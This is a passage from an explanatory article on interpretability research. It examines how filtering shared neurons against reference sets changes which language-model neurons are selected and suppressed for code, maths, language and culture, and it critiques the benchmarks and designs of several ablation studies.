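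Larger increases in perplexity also don't always come with larger drops in accuracy. Suppressing the unfiltered code selection raises perplexity on the Python tasks to 3.6 times its original value, but the model still solves 74 per cent of them. Suppressing the filtered selection raises perplexity to only 1.8 times its original value, yet the model solves 3 per cent. On Wikipedia text, suppressing the unfiltered code selection raises perplexity more than eightfold without lowering the MMLU-Redux score.

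The benchmarks probably miss some of the damage from suppressing the unfiltered neurons, because they test the model only on questions and instructions. Perplexity on plain text may exaggerate the damage to normal use, if the suppressed neurons matter mainly when the model reads text without a chat format. Either way, the low collateral damage in the unfiltered ISI doesn't show that the model is otherwise intact.

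### Other scores under the same filter

Wang and colleagues apply the same filter to several other scores, which helps separate its effect from that of RACE. The unfiltered selections again contain five neurons per layer, and the filtered ones contain 1 per cent.

| Score | Code ISI, unfiltered | Code ISI, filtered | Maths ISI, unfiltered | Maths ISI, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 2.91 | 2.65 | 2.93 | 1.76 |
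| Plain average alignment | 2.79 | 2.26 | 2.47 | 1.36 |
| Average activation | 2.22 | 2.22 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| GxAct (gradient-based) | 0.04 | 1.29 | 0.46 | 1.46 |
| AttnLRP (gradient-based) | 1.15 | 1.07 | 1.04 | 0.78 |

GxAct provides the clearest evidence for the filter. Without it, suppressing the top five neurons per layer for code reduces MATH-500 from 94.40 to 1.80 and MMLU-Redux from 81.37 to 15.25. The MMLU-Redux score is worse than guessing, so the model must often fail to give a valid answer. With the filter, suppressing 19 times as many neurons leaves MATH-500 at 79.23 and MMLU-Redux at 78.49, while MBPP+ falls to 23.81. Suppressing more neurons should have lowered the MATH-500 and MMLU-Redux scores further, so the improvement almost certainly comes from selecting different neurons.

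With the filter, simple scores do nearly as well as RACE for code. Average activation, which ignores the direction in which a neuron writes, has an ISI of 2.22, and suppressing the neurons selected with it leaves the model with 11 to 12 per cent accuracy on the two code benchmarks. Average activation does much worse than RACE for maths, so the choice of score still matters in that case.

The gap between RACE and the plain average is harder to interpret. With this many tokens, the two methods should select almost the same neurons, yet their filtered ISI values for code differ by 0.39. Nearly all of that difference comes from AMC. Accuracy there is 75.11 per cent after suppressing the neurons RACE selects and 63.43 per cent after suppressing those the plain average selects, a difference of about 16 problems. Either a few neurons near the cutoff have large effects, or the benchmark results vary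 more than the three-run averages suggest. The paper gives no error bars to help decide between these explanations.

The damage to the model's code ability depends on which neurons Wang and colleagues suppress, not just on how many. They don't test a random selection of 97 neurons per layer, but other selections of this size do far less damage. When they scored neurons only at the first token of each answer, suppressing the filtered top 1 per cent left MBPP+ at 70.37 and HumanEval+ at 76.83. When they divided each neuron's average by its standard deviation, suppressing the selected neurons didn't lower either benchmark.

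### Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3.1-32B

Wang and colleagues repeat the filtered maths experiment on two larger models. They don't report an ISI for Llama, so the value in the table comes from applying their formula.

| Model and selection | MATH-500 | AMC | GPQA | MMLU-Redux | ISI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, intact | 50.40 | 24.63 | 29.80 | 72.91 | |
| 50 neurons per layer (0.35%) | 8.80 | 2.24 | 24.75 | 69.89 | 2.36 |
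| OLMo-3.1-32B, intact | 86.40 | 79.85 | 48.60 | 84.70 | |
| 1% (about 276 per layer) | 56.80 | 14.18 | 39.83 | 82.72 | 1.65 |
| 5% (about 1,382 per layer) | 6.72 | 7.46 | 37.79 | 77.79 | 1.73 |

The Llama calculation also includes ARC, a set of school science questions on which accuracy barely changes (86.16 to 85.71). In both models, accuracy falls far more on maths than on general knowledge. A larger share of neurons has to be suppressed in OLMo than in Llama before MATH-500 accuracy falls close to zero. Llama's GPQA score falls to the level of guessing, but it started less than 5 points above that.

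Suppressing an equal number of the neurons that contribute most strongly against their module's output had almost no effect on Llama, which scored 51.00 on MATH-500. So the result again depends on which neurons Wang and colleagues select. In OLMo, filtered average activation comes fairly close to RACE, with an ISI of 1.47 at 1 per cent and 1.50 at 5 per cent.

These ISI values aren't directly comparable with the 1.76 for Qwen, because the Llama and OLMo tests leave out the two code benchmarks. Without those, Qwen's filtered maths selection would have an ISI of 2.18. The Llama and OLMo experiments also don't include an unfiltered selection, so they show that filtered suppression is fairly specific in other models, but not that the filter causes this.

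### Adding and removing common neurons

In 2024, Chen and colleagues tested the effect of the exclusion step more directly on Llama-2-7B, a model that is now several generations old. For each multiple-choice question, they set up to 20 chosen neurons to zero and measured the average change in the probability of the correct answer, both for that question and for questions from unrelated fields. Dividing the size of the first change by the size of the second gives a ratio that is higher for more specific neurons.

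| Selection | Subjects: own question | Subjects: unrelated | Ratio | Languages: own question | Languages: unrelated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution only | −82.82% | −74.09% | 1.1 | −81.62% | −36.93% | 2.2 |
| With frequency discount | −59.34% | −33.59% | 1.8 | −71.45% | −8.40% | 8.5 |
| Discount, common neurons removed | −27.65% | −4.95% | 5.6 | −56.20% | +1.56% | 36.0 |

Removing the common neurons makes the selection more specific in both datasets, but it also halves the effect on the subject questions, from 59 to 28 per cent. Some of this drop is because Chen and colleagues don't replace the neurons they remove, which leaves an average of about 13 of the 20 for subjects and 15 for languages.

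The ratio of 36.0 for languages overstates the improvement. The unrelated questions changed by only 1.56 per cent, and a change of 3 per cent would have roughly halved the ratio. The drop in collateral damage from 8.40 to 1.56 per cent describes the improvement more reliably.

The multiple-choice format probably also accounts for part of the gain. Suppressing the common neurons that promote option letters lowers the probability of the correct letter whatever the subject, so not suppressing them reduces the damage to performance on unrelated questions.

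Doubling the neurons' activations shows the same trade-off more strongly. With the common neurons included, the probability of the correct answer rises by an average of 919 per cent for subject questions and 328 per cent for unrelated ones. Without them, it rises by 77 and 18 per cent. Excluding the common neurons improves the ratio between the two increases from 2.8 to 4.4, but the increase for subject questions is only a twelfth as large.

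Some 2026 studies also find specific effects in newer models. *Identifying Good and Bad Neurons for Task-Level Controllable LLMs* (2026) finds that the neurons left after excluding those common to several tasks mainly affect their own task. Han and colleagues, whose paired inputs already cancel out many generic neurons, suppressed the neurons for one task and tested the model on others. Suppressing the language neurons lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4 per cent and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5 per cent. The models then made grammatical errors, but their reasoning was largely intact. With neurons for physical reasoning suppressed, the models wrote well-formed sentences that reached wrong conclusions.

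A smaller selection can also be more specific than a larger one from the same ranking. In *Neuron Level Analysis of Large Language Model in Legal Domain Reasoning* (2026), suppressing the top 1 per cent of neurons by attribution score reduced performance to nearly zero on every task. The paper suggests that a selection this large includes many generally important neurons. Suppressing the top 0.3 per cent harmed only the target task in some combinations of model and task, such as GPT-OSS-20B on grade-school maths and Gemma-4-E4B on translation, but not in others. Studies therefore need to vary the filter and the budget separately.

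### Removing maths weights

*Math Neurosurgery*, another study from 2024, compares filtered and unfiltered selections of individual weights in five older models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. It uses Wanda to score weights on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, with either MMLU (general knowledge) or the RACE reading test as the reference set. The unfiltered baseline uses the same scores but selects every weight in the top K per cent for maths. In both cases, the selected weights are set to zero.

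Suppressing either selection of neurons, filtered or unfiltered, destroys the models' maths ability. Suppressing the unfiltered selection also destroys their performance on MMLU and the RACE reading test, but suppressing the filtered one reduces it only about as much as removing the same number of random weights. This random baseline is useful because it shows how much damage to other abilities to expect from the size of the intervention alone.

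This filter doesn't replace the weights it removes, so the filtered selection is smaller than the unfiltered one, the opposite of the size difference in the RACE experiments. In Llama-3.2-1B, the filtered selection starts from the top 15 per cent of weights in each layer and keeps less than 2 per cent of the model's parameters. Its smaller size could explain some of the reduction in collateral damage.

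Size is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though. The unfiltered selection eliminates maths performance at every value of K in the study, even 0.01 per cent, so a tiny number of top-ranked weights must be enough to cause the loss. Qwen3-4B collapses similarly at ten neurons per layer. The filtered selection can contain many more weights and still leave general abilities mostly intact.

*Math Neurosurgery* also tests for collateral damage on data that the filter didn't use. When the filter uses the RACE reading test, MMLU serves as a separate test, and vice versa. The paper tests the models on eight other tasks that played no part in the selection. Suppressing the neurons selected with the filter mostly preserves performance on the general language tasks, including perplexity on WikiText. Suppressing those selected without it raises that perplexity so much that the paper leaves it off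 the plots.

The eight tasks also make it much less likely that the pruned models have lost only the ability to write long answers. GSM8K requires a long written solution, while most of the tests of general ability are multiple choice, so a model that could no longer write long answers would seem to have lost only maths. One of the pruned models does repeat the same sentence about a gift of $15 until it runs out of space. But pruning also removes the models' ability on MathQA, which is multiple choice.

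An entropy rule based on LAPE, but applied to maths, reading and general knowledge instead of languages, gave inconsistent results across the five models. The choice of filtering rule therefore matters too, although this comparison also uses a different score and whole neurons instead of weights.

### Amplifying maths weights

Amplification is a different kind of test from suppression, because almost any damage can lower accuracy but few changes raise it. *Math Neurosurgery* multiplies the filtered weights by 1.1 in the four smaller models and by 1.01 in the 8-billion-parameter one. Accuracy on GSM8K rises by 3 to 6 percentage points, or 4 to 17 per cent relative to the intact model. Amplifying the unfiltered weights tends to lower accuracy or raise it only slightly.

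The gains are small for the size of the test. GSM8K accuracy is measured on 200 problems, so an increase of 3 to 6 points means 6 to 12 more correct answers. The study repeats the experiment five times with different data for scoring the weights, but always tests on the same 200 problems. It also reports the best share of weights and multiplier for each model. These were apparently chosen on the same problems, which would make the gains look larger than they would be on new ones.

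Amplifying random weights also helped in some models, but not consistently. A similar experiment on harder problems from the MATH dataset gave relative gains of 5 to 35 per cent, so the improvement isn't limited to GSM8K. None of the methods noticeably lowered performance on MMLU or the RACE reading test, even without a filter. With multipliers this close to 1, there was little damage to other abilities for the filter to prevent, so it mainly helped by making the improvement in maths more reliable.

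## How the choice of reference set changes the result

Whether a neuron counts as specific depends on the reference set. For example, a neuron that helps the model close brackets in Python would score high on programming tasks and low on encyclopedia articles, so a filter that uses Wikipedia text would keep it as a code neuron. That is the right result for a researcher who studies programming in general, but the wrong one for a researcher who studies a single kind of Python expression, because the neuron is active in nearly all Python code.

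### One general corpus instead of another

To check whether their results depend on WikiText-2, Wang and colleagues repeated the filtered code experiment on Qwen3-4B with FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, as the reference set. They took 10,000 documents from a random sample, excluding texts shorter than 80 characters and truncating the rest at 2,000 characters. The table shows accuracy in per cent after they suppressed the top 1 per cent of MLP neurons with each reference set.

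| Benchmark | WikiText-2 | FineWeb | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 3.17 | 3.70 | 0.53 |
| HumanEval+ | 1.22 | 2.44 | 1.22 |
| MATH-500 | 85.41 | 84.40 | 1.01 |
| AMC | 75.11 | 73.14 | 1.97 |
| MMLU-Redux | 82.35 | 82.68 | 0.33 |
| GPQA | 52.53 | 55.56 | 3.03 |

The scores differ by 1.35 percentage points on average and by at most 3.03 points, on GPQA, which amounts to six of 198 questions. The ISI, calculated with the formula from the previous section, falls only from 2.65 to 2.53.

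Wang and colleagues conclude that the pattern is robust to the choice of reference corpus. It seems not to depend on peculiarities of Wikipedia, such as its formal style, at least for code neurons in this one model. But they don't report how many neurons appear on both exclusion lists. The lists may be almost identical, or they may differ but share the few neurons whose suppression makes the model collapse. In the second case, almost any English text would work as a reference.

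Both corpora are also general text that the model takes as input rather than generates, so swapping one for the other doesn't test a reference set that closely resembles the target.

### What general text leaves in

Maths and code are a useful test because they resemble each other more than either resembles an encyclopedia. In the results above, suppressing each filtered selection raised perplexity by about a quarter on the other subject, but by less than 3 per cent on Wikipedia text. Suppressing the maths neurons also made the model solve about 46 fewer MBPP+ tasks.

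The KL divergence from the intact model shows the same pattern.

| Neurons suppressed | Python tasks | Maths problems | WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, filtered | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Maths, filtered | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.03 |

The code neurons' effect on the model's predictions is 38 per cent as large on maths as on Python, and about 11 times as large on maths as on Wikipedia text. By this measure, they are much more specific to code when the reference set is Wikipedia text than when it is maths.

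The benchmarks used to measure collateral damage also serve as a reference. For the filtered code selection, all the collateral damage in the ISI comes from the two maths benchmarks, because scores don't fall on either knowledge benchmark. With the same neurons suppressed, the ISI rises from 2.65 to 4.58 if we calculate it with the knowledge benchmarks alone, and falls to 2.03 with the maths benchmarks alone.

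Code and maths could share these neurons for at least two reasons. Both require the model to keep track of variables and work through several steps, so the neurons may support a common skill. Both target sets also consist of long answers that the model writes, so the neurons may instead help it lay out those answers. The MMLU-Redux score did not fall, which is some evidence against the second explanation, but multiple-choice questions may need less layout than a full solution.

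Wang and colleagues don't report filtering the code neurons against maths solutions, or the maths neurons against code. Filtering the code neurons this way would probably make suppressing them less damaging to maths. But if the shared neurons support a common skill, the filter might also leave more of the model's programming ability intact, because some neurons used for programming would no longer be suppressed.

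### Suppressing Python comprehensions

General text is an even looser reference when the target is one habit within a domain. One such habit is using Python comprehensions, which are compact expressions that build a collection from a loop. For example, `[n*n for n in nums]` squares every number in a list. A programmer can write an ordinary loop instead, so in principle a model could stop using comprehensions and still program just as well.

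Wang and colleagues collected 1,000 Python statements that contain comprehensions from The Stack, a public collection of source code. They used Python's parser to find each comprehension and kept the smallest complete statement around it. They gave the model both these statements and the Wikipedia text as input, so the target and reference scores don't differ in that respect. They then filtered the neurons against WikiText-2 and suppressed ten per layer.

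As a control, they suppressed ten neurons per layer that they had scored on the general coding tasks in MBPP+ and filtered in the same way. The table shows how many solutions contain at least one comprehension and what percentage of those solutions are correct.

| Neurons suppressed | MBPP+: solutions | MBPP+: correct | HumanEval+: solutions | HumanEval+: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 92.73% | 36 | 86.11% |
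| General code | 44 | 97.73% | 33 | 81.82% |
| Comprehensions | 16 | 87.50% | 14 | 85.71% |

Suppressing the comprehension neurons cuts such solutions by 71 per cent on MBPP+ and 61 per cent on HumanEval+, while the control cuts them by only 20 and 8 per cent. Since the two selections have the same size and the same reference set, the narrower target led to different neurons. But this control tests the choice of target, not whether general text was a suitable reference.

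The correctness figures cover only solutions that still use comprehensions. On MBPP+, 14 of the remaining 16 are correct, compared with 51 of 55 for the intact model. The paper gives no overall accuracy for this selection, so we can't tell how the model does on the other tasks. It may now solve them with ordinary loops, which would mean it has lost only its tendency to use comprehensions. If its code fails instead, the loss of 37 correct solutions would lower MBPP+ accuracy by about 10 points.

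Wang and colleagues print five tasks that the intact model solves and the altered model fails. In one, the intact model returns `[num ** 2 for num in nums]`, while the altered model returns `[num**2]`, without the loop. In another, the altered model writes `[string for len(string) == size]`, an attempted comprehension with the middle missing, which Python can't parse. If the researchers used Python's parser to count comprehensions in the model's answers, they would have missed this attempt, and some of the apparent decline would come from malformed comprehensions.

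In the other three examples, the intact model's solution contains no comprehension, yet the altered model's code is broken. In two of them, the altered model leaves out a closing parenthesis. Five examples are too few to tell how often this happens, but they show that the damage extends to ordinary Python. One would expect this if some of the suppressed neurons support Python in general but aren't active on Wikipedia text.

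Python without comprehensions would be a better reference for this question. The next table gives scores for four imaginary neurons.

| Imaginary neuron | Comprehensions | General text | Other Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places commas | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Closes brackets | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Adds a `for` clause after an expression | 6 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Links sentences | 1 | 8 | 0.5 |

Suppose the researcher excludes two neurons and selects one. Without a filter, the comma neuron ranks first. With general text as the reference, the filter excludes the comma and sentence neurons and selects the bracket neuron. With other Python as the reference, it excludes the comma and bracket neurons and selects the neuron that adds a `for` clause.

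If a real selection made this way still reduced comprehensions while overall accuracy stayed about the same, that would be much stronger evidence that the neurons are specific to comprehensions. If comprehensions no longer declined, the original effect probably came from neurons that support Python more broadly.

The general-code control makes the second outcome less likely but doesn't rule it out. The printed examples show that the model's full answers to coding tasks contain long explanations in English. Neurons that handle brackets and loops may therefore rank lower on those answers than on bare statements, so the control may have left many of them active.

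### Subtracting language from culture

Research on culture faces a similar problem, because text about Danish culture is often in Danish. A ranking of neurons for such text will contain many that respond to the language itself. Namazifard and Galke (2025), in *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models*, use a reference set of text in the same language.

They first find language neurons with LAPE, the entropy method of Tang and colleagues, on Wikipedia articles in English, German, Danish, Chinese, Russian and Persian. They then apply the same calculation to text from the six associated cultures, which they gathered from 69 existing datasets of proverbs, survey statements, poems, dialects and other material. In both cases they keep the 1 per cent of neurons with the lowest entropy. If $C_m$ is the set of neurons for culture $m$ and $L_k$ the set for its language, the "pure"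 culture neurons are

$$P_m = C_m \setminus L_k .$$

Removing the neurons that also appear in the reference set, without replacing them, leaves an average of 56.7 per cent of the culture neurons in the four models that Namazifard and Galke examined, which have 7 to 12 billion parameters.

They then suppressed the neurons and measured perplexity on separate text from each culture. Suppressing all of a culture's neurons raised perplexity on its text the most, and suppressing only the pure ones produced about 76.3 per cent of that increase. The effect on text from other cultures was small. Suppressing an equal number of random neurons had a negligible effect.

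So most of the effect remains without the language neurons. It's harder to say whether the remaining neurons represent culture. Wikipedia matches the language of the target text but not its genre, so a neuron that responds to Danish slang or dialogue could be inactive on encyclopedia articles and be mistaken for a pure culture neuron. This matters less under Namazifard and Galke's definition, which deliberately includes dialect and style in culture, but a reader might understand "culture independent of language" more narrowly.

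The result also depends on the cutoff. A neuron just outside the lowest 1 per cent by language entropy stays in the culture set, although it may be nearly as language-specific as one just inside. Rankings also vary with the text used to score the neurons, as the overlap counts showed, so some neurons would remain after the subtraction even if exactly the same neurons were involved in culture and language.

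The intervention test has a similar gap. The other cultures' texts are in other languages, so suppressing ordinary Danish-language neurons should also leave perplexity on those texts mostly unchanged. A better test would use neutral text in the same language, such as Danish Wikipedia articles not used in the scoring. If suppressing the pure neurons raised perplexity on these articles as much as on Danish cultural text, the neurons would not be specific to culture.

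The choice of reference also explains why Namazifard and Galke found no neurons common to all six pure culture sets. The entropy score uses the cultures as references for one another, so it would exclude a general culture neuron even if the model had one. Namazifard and Galke instead take the result as a sign that cultural representations are highly specific.

### General knowledge or reading comprehension

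*Math Neurosurgery* uses two reference sets, MMLU and the RACE reading test, and its filter keeps a different number of parameters with each. In Llama-3.2-1B, it keeps 1.51 per cent of the parameters with MMLU and 1.84 per cent with RACE.

Using MMLU as the reference set probably excludes more weights than using the reading test because MMLU is closer to the target. It contains some maths questions, as *Math Neurosurgery* acknowledges, so some weights that support maths may rank high on it and be excluded. The same weights could be kept if the reading test were the reference.

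The choice of reference dataset affects which weights are selected more than the choice of examples from it. The MMLU selection is 18 per cent smaller than the reading test selection, so at least 18 per cent of the weights selected with the reading test can't be in it. The difference may be greater, but the paper doesn't report how much the two selections overlap. By contrast, keeping the reference dataset fixed and drawing new random samples from both datasets changes about 5 per cent of the selected weights at most, if the samples contain at least 100 examples.

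Yet removing either selection has much the same effect, so destroying the model's maths ability apparently doesn't require removing the extra weights selected when the reading test is the reference. Two references can lead to noticeably different selections without a clear difference in the outcome. The selections behind the FineWeb result could differ in a similar way.

However, neither reference closely matches maths. A weight that supports step-by-step reasoning in both maths and programming could rank low on MMLU and the reading test. None of the eight additional tasks in *Math Neurosurgery* involves programming, so the study doesn't test for the kind of damage that the filtered maths neurons cause in Qwen3-4B.

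### How closely to match the reference

A matched reference set shares as much as possible with the target set except the behaviour under study. It can remove neurons for subject matter, syntax and answer format that a general-text reference would miss. It also supports a more precise claim, since showing that neurons are specific to comprehensions relative to other Python code rules out many explanations that a comparison with Wikipedia leaves open.

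But the reference set can match the target too closely. If the two were identical, their neuron rankings would be the same. With budgets of 97 neurons each for exclusion and selection, the filter would discard the top 97 and select ranks 98 to 194, which are no more specific than the ones it discarded. A nearly identical reference would lead to mostly the same selection, with small random differences between the two rankings determining the rest.

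Very small differences can also mislead rules that compare scores directly. D'Souza (2026), in *Can We Locate and Prevent Stereotypes in LLMs?*, used a closely matched set of sentences to look for units in GPT-2 Small that respond to stereotypes. The sentences come in groups of three that differ only in how they fill a blank, with a stereotype, its opposite or an unrelated word. The score for a unit with activations $a_s$, $a_o$ and $a_u$ on these three is

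$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{a_s}{a_o}+\frac{a_s}{a_u}\right),$$

which D'Souza averages over sentences about the same group of people. The highest scores exceed 700,000, which might suggest extremely specialised units. But when D'Souza suppressed the 100 highest-scoring units of each of three types one at a time, the likelihood of the stereotyped word fell by an average of only 0.01 to 0.03 per cent. The largest single reduction was also small, although the paper gives it as 0.71 per cent in a table and 2.38 per cent in the text. Suppressing between 41 and 51 per cent of the units, depending on their type, made the stereotype more likely.

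At least some of these extreme scores arise because the ratio divides by an activation that may be close to zero. A unit with activations of 0.5 on the stereotype, 0.000001 on its opposite and 0.5 on the unrelated word scores about 250,000, although its activation changes by only 0.5. One such sentence is enough to dominate the average. Other units may also be able to take over the role of a single unit, so the result doesn't show that a matched reference is useless. Han and colleagues use paired inputs that are even more closely matched, but their score doesn't involve such a division, and the neurons selected with it had large and specific effects.

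A more common risk is that a matched reference removes neurons the behaviour needs. A comprehension and an ordinary loop both use `for` and `in`, and both require the model to track a variable. If the reference consists of loops that build the same lists, the filter may discard the neurons that handle these shared features. The model might then still write comprehensions when the remaining neurons are suppressed, even though it couldn't write them without the discarded ones.

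Researchers can try several references instead of settling on one in advance. For comprehensions, they could filter first against general text, then ordinary Python, and finally loops that do the same job. If ordinary code stops breaking at the second step while comprehensions still decline, general text was too loose a reference. If the effect on comprehensions disappears only at the third step, the behaviour probably depends on neurons it shares with loops. Researchers would need to measure overall coding accuracy at each step, including on solutions that no longer contain a comprehension.

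## Useful shared neurons that a filter discards

A filter that removes shared neurons may also remove some that the behaviour depends on. This may have happened with the attention channels in Qwen3-4B. Wang and colleagues' results for code are much more specific with five unfiltered channels per layer than with the filtered top 1 per cent (26 or 41 channels, depending on which of the paper's figures is right).

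### Attention channels in three models

The table shows accuracy in per cent after suppression of attention channels in Qwen3-4B.

| Benchmark | Intact model | Code, unfiltered (5) | Code, filtered (1%) | Maths, unfiltered (5) | Maths, filtered (1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP+ | 82.28 | 55.03 | 65.87 | 73.28 | 71.43 |
| HumanEval+ | 83.54 | 45.73 | 80.49 | 51.83 | 84.76 |
| MATH-500 | 94.40 | 89.00 | 90.30 | 94.20 | 90.60 |
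| AMC | 87.31 | 72.39 | 68.66 | 84.33 | 72.39 |
| MMLU-Redux | 81.37 | 78.91 | 79.07 | 80.18 | 78.54 |
| GPQA | 45.45 | 44.95 | 44.41 | 42.42 | 40.91 |
| ISI | | 1.62 | 0.29 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

For code, the filter lowers average target damage from 0.39 to 0.12, while collateral damage goes from 0.07 to 0.08. The filter therefore removes most of the effect on code without reducing damage to the other benchmarks.

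The difference in budget can't explain the lost effect. The filter follows the same target ranking, so the larger selection still includes all of the original five channels except those on the exclusion list. Unless suppressing extra channels repairs the damage, the lost effect must come from channels that the filter excluded.

Wang and colleagues tentatively offer a similar explanation. Attention channels overlap more across domains than MLP neurons do, so a filter removes more of them, including reusable channels that help with the target, and leaves a weaker signal.

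Alternatively, attention channels may carry little domain-specific signal. The maths results support this explanation. The unfiltered ISI is already 0.00 and MATH-500 accuracy barely changes, so the unfiltered selection contained no maths signal for the filter to discard.

Suppressing the same maths-ranked channels cuts HumanEval+ accuracy to 51.83, almost as low as suppressing the code-ranked channels does. Suppressing the code-ranked channels raises perplexity by 30 per cent on Python tasks and 26 per cent on maths problems, and suppressing the maths-ranked ones raises it by 28 per cent on both. The two rankings probably share many of their top channels, which matter a lot for HumanEval+ and very little for MATH-500.

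So the unfiltered code ISI of 1.62 partly reflects how heavily performance on one benchmark depends on channels that also rank high for maths. If we measure target damage on MBPP+ alone, the ISI is 1.46 without the filter and 0.83 with it. The filter still weakens the effect on code, but the gap is less than half as large.

Another result shows that Qwen3-4B has attention channels that matter more for maths than for code, and the RACE score seems to miss them. Wang and colleagues ranked channels by average activation and filtered them. Suppressing the top 1 per cent for maths lowered MATH-500 to 73.20 and AMC to 41.60, while both code benchmarks lost less than 5 points. The ISI was 1.28, compared with 0.00 for five unfiltered channels ranked the same way.

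Results from the larger models are inconclusive. In OLMo-3.1-32B, the filtered attention ISI for maths is 0.00 whether Wang and colleagues suppress 1 or 5 per cent of the channels. They didn't test an unfiltered selection there, so the filter may have discarded the signal or there may have been none to discard. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing 50 filtered channels per layer (1.2 per cent) lowers MATH-500 from 50.40 to 27.00 and AMC from 24.63 to 6.72, but lowers MMLU-Redux only from 72.91 to 67.35. The ISI calculated from these scores is 1.65, so filtering can leave a fairly specific selection of attention channels in some models.

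### Neurons that all languages share

To find out how much a model depends on its shared neurons, researchers can suppress them directly. Wang, Haddow and colleagues (2024), in *Sharing Matters*, did this for MLP neurons and languages, mainly in BLOOMZ-7B. They gave the model the same question in ten languages and recorded which neurons had an activation above zero at the last token of the prompt, where the model starts its answer. They then put each neuron into one of four classes:

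- **All-shared** neurons are active in all ten languages.
- **Partly shared** neurons are active in some languages, but more than one.
- **Specific** neurons are active in exactly one language.
- **Inactive** neurons are active in none.

In XNLI, one of the tasks, the model decides whether a statement is true, false or inconclusive given another statement. The table shows accuracy after setting each class of neurons to zero, averaged over the nine languages with published results. Llama-2-7B-chat is a second model in the study.

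| Neurons suppressed | Share of BLOOMZ neurons | BLOOMZ accuracy | Share of Llama neurons | Llama accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 46.7 | 0% | 48.0 |
| All-shared | 9.85% | 9.3 | 22.42% | 5.2 |
| Partly shared | 10.30% | 46.2 | 17.48% | 48.9 |
| Specific | 3.12% | 46.4 | 4.75% | 48.0 |
| Inactive | 76.73% | 31.4 | 55.35% | 13.2 |
| Random | 15% | 46.3 | 25% | 40.8 |

Only the all-shared neurons have a large effect relative to how many there are. In a second task, the model reads a made-up fact in English and answers a question about it. Suppressing the all-shared neurons lowered accuracy on English questions from 96.2 to 11.0, while suppressing the specific neurons left it at 96.1.

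These results show that the model depends on its all-shared neurons, but not that those neurons belong to the mechanism for any particular task or language. Random guessing on XNLI would score about 33 per cent, so a model that scores 9 per cent must often fail to give a valid answer. This looks like the general collapse that a filter is supposed to prevent.

The small effect of suppressing the specific neurons is also less informative than it seems. Each is active in only one language, so if they are spread evenly over the ten languages, only about 0.3 per cent of BLOOMZ's neurons are both specific and active when it reads French. Suppressing the other nine tenths of the specific neurons changes little on French text. The all-shared neurons are all active in French, so although there are only three times as many of them, suppressing them removes about 30 times as many active neurons.

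The classes were also unstable. Almost no neuron stayed in the same class for every example in a task, and less than 10 per cent of the inactive neurons stayed inactive throughout. But a neuron could have a fairly consistent role and still fail this test. The factual task has 348 examples, so a neuron with a 99 per cent chance of keeping its class on each example, independently of the others, would have only a 3 per cent chance of keeping it on all of them.

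Even so, the instability is a problem for a fixed exclusion list. A neuron that is active in every language on one question may be active in only two on the next, but it stays on the list for both. The classes also depend on which languages the researcher includes. In BLOOMZ, the proportion of partly shared neurons rose as Wang, Haddow and colleagues increased the number of languages from three to nine.

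Later studies have examined similar questions with different designs. In *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?*, Zhang, Lai and colleagues (2025) classified neurons by how often they were active over whole answers to maths problems in ten languages. A neuron counted towards a language only if it was active unusually often in that language, so faint or rare activity didn't make it shared. Suppressing a language's specific and partly shared neurons together harmed performance in that language more than suppressing the specific ones alone, and had little effect on other languages.

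This differs from the 2024 result, in which the partly shared neurons hardly mattered. The stricter threshold for activity may explain the difference. But Zhang and colleagues added the partly shared neurons to the specific ones instead of testing them separately. This made the selection larger, which may account for some of the additional damage.

Specific neurons also matter more in other studies. When Tang and colleagues suppressed neurons selected by entropy for one language, they mainly harmed that language, although suppressing Chinese neurons also affected Japanese and vice versa. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied the same method to programming languages. When a language had no neurons exclusive to it, suppressing the neurons selected for it also harmed other languages.

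The 2026 paper *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* compares parameters that are important in all languages with those that are especially important in one. It measures how well a model's internal states match activity in the human brain's language network. Disabling the shared parameters had a larger effect on this match than disabling the language-specific ones. The paper suggests that the language-specific parameters adjust a shared computation rather than replace it. If so, a list of only the language-specific parameters would leave out most of what the model does when it processes a language.

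### The assumption behind subtraction

A filter subtracts one list of active neurons from another. Treating the remaining neurons as the mechanism of a behaviour assumes that the behaviour adds new parts to the model's ordinary computation without changing how the existing parts work together. Neuroscientists call this assumption pure insertion.

Early brain-imaging studies relied on subtracting the activity recorded during one task from the activity recorded during another that included an extra mental process. In *Modules and brain mapping*, Friston and Price (2011) say they once shared the misconception that the remaining activity could be attributed to the extra process. Researchers can attribute it that way only after ruling out that the extra process changes what the rest of the brain is doing.

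*The trouble with cognitive subtraction* (Friston et al., 1996) gives object naming as an example. Naming a pictured object involves recognising it and retrieving the sound of its name. The inferotemporal cortex, a region in the lower part of the temporal lobe, responds when people recognise objects, and this response changes greatly when they also retrieve the object's name. Retrieving a name alone doesn't activate the region, so a study of name retrieval alone would miss the region's role in retrieving names during object naming.

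They found this with a factorial design, which tests every combination of two factors. Here the combinations are neither process, each process alone, and both together. The two processes interact if the effect of one depends on whether the other is present.

The same can happen with two neurons in a language model. Suppose neuron S holds the most recent number in the text and is active on maths, recipes and news. Neuron T is active only on maths and signals that the model should double a number. A neuron in a later layer multiplies the two signals, as neurons in models such as Llama can, and the model needs the product to answer correctly.

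| | T active | T suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| **S active** | Correct | Wrong |
| **S suppressed** | Wrong | Wrong |

T is inactive on Wikipedia text, so the product is zero whether or not S is active. If S has no other use, suppressing it does no harm there. But S scores high on both datasets, so the filter excludes it and selects only T. Suppressing T then removes the model's ability to double numbers and causes no collateral damage, which makes the selection look ideal. The selection is still an incomplete explanation, because doubling depends on S just as much, and T has nothing to double without it.

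Here the filter only spoils the explanation, but it can spoil the intervention too if S and T are backups for each other.

| | T active | T suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| **S active** | Correct | Correct |
| **S suppressed** | Correct | Wrong |

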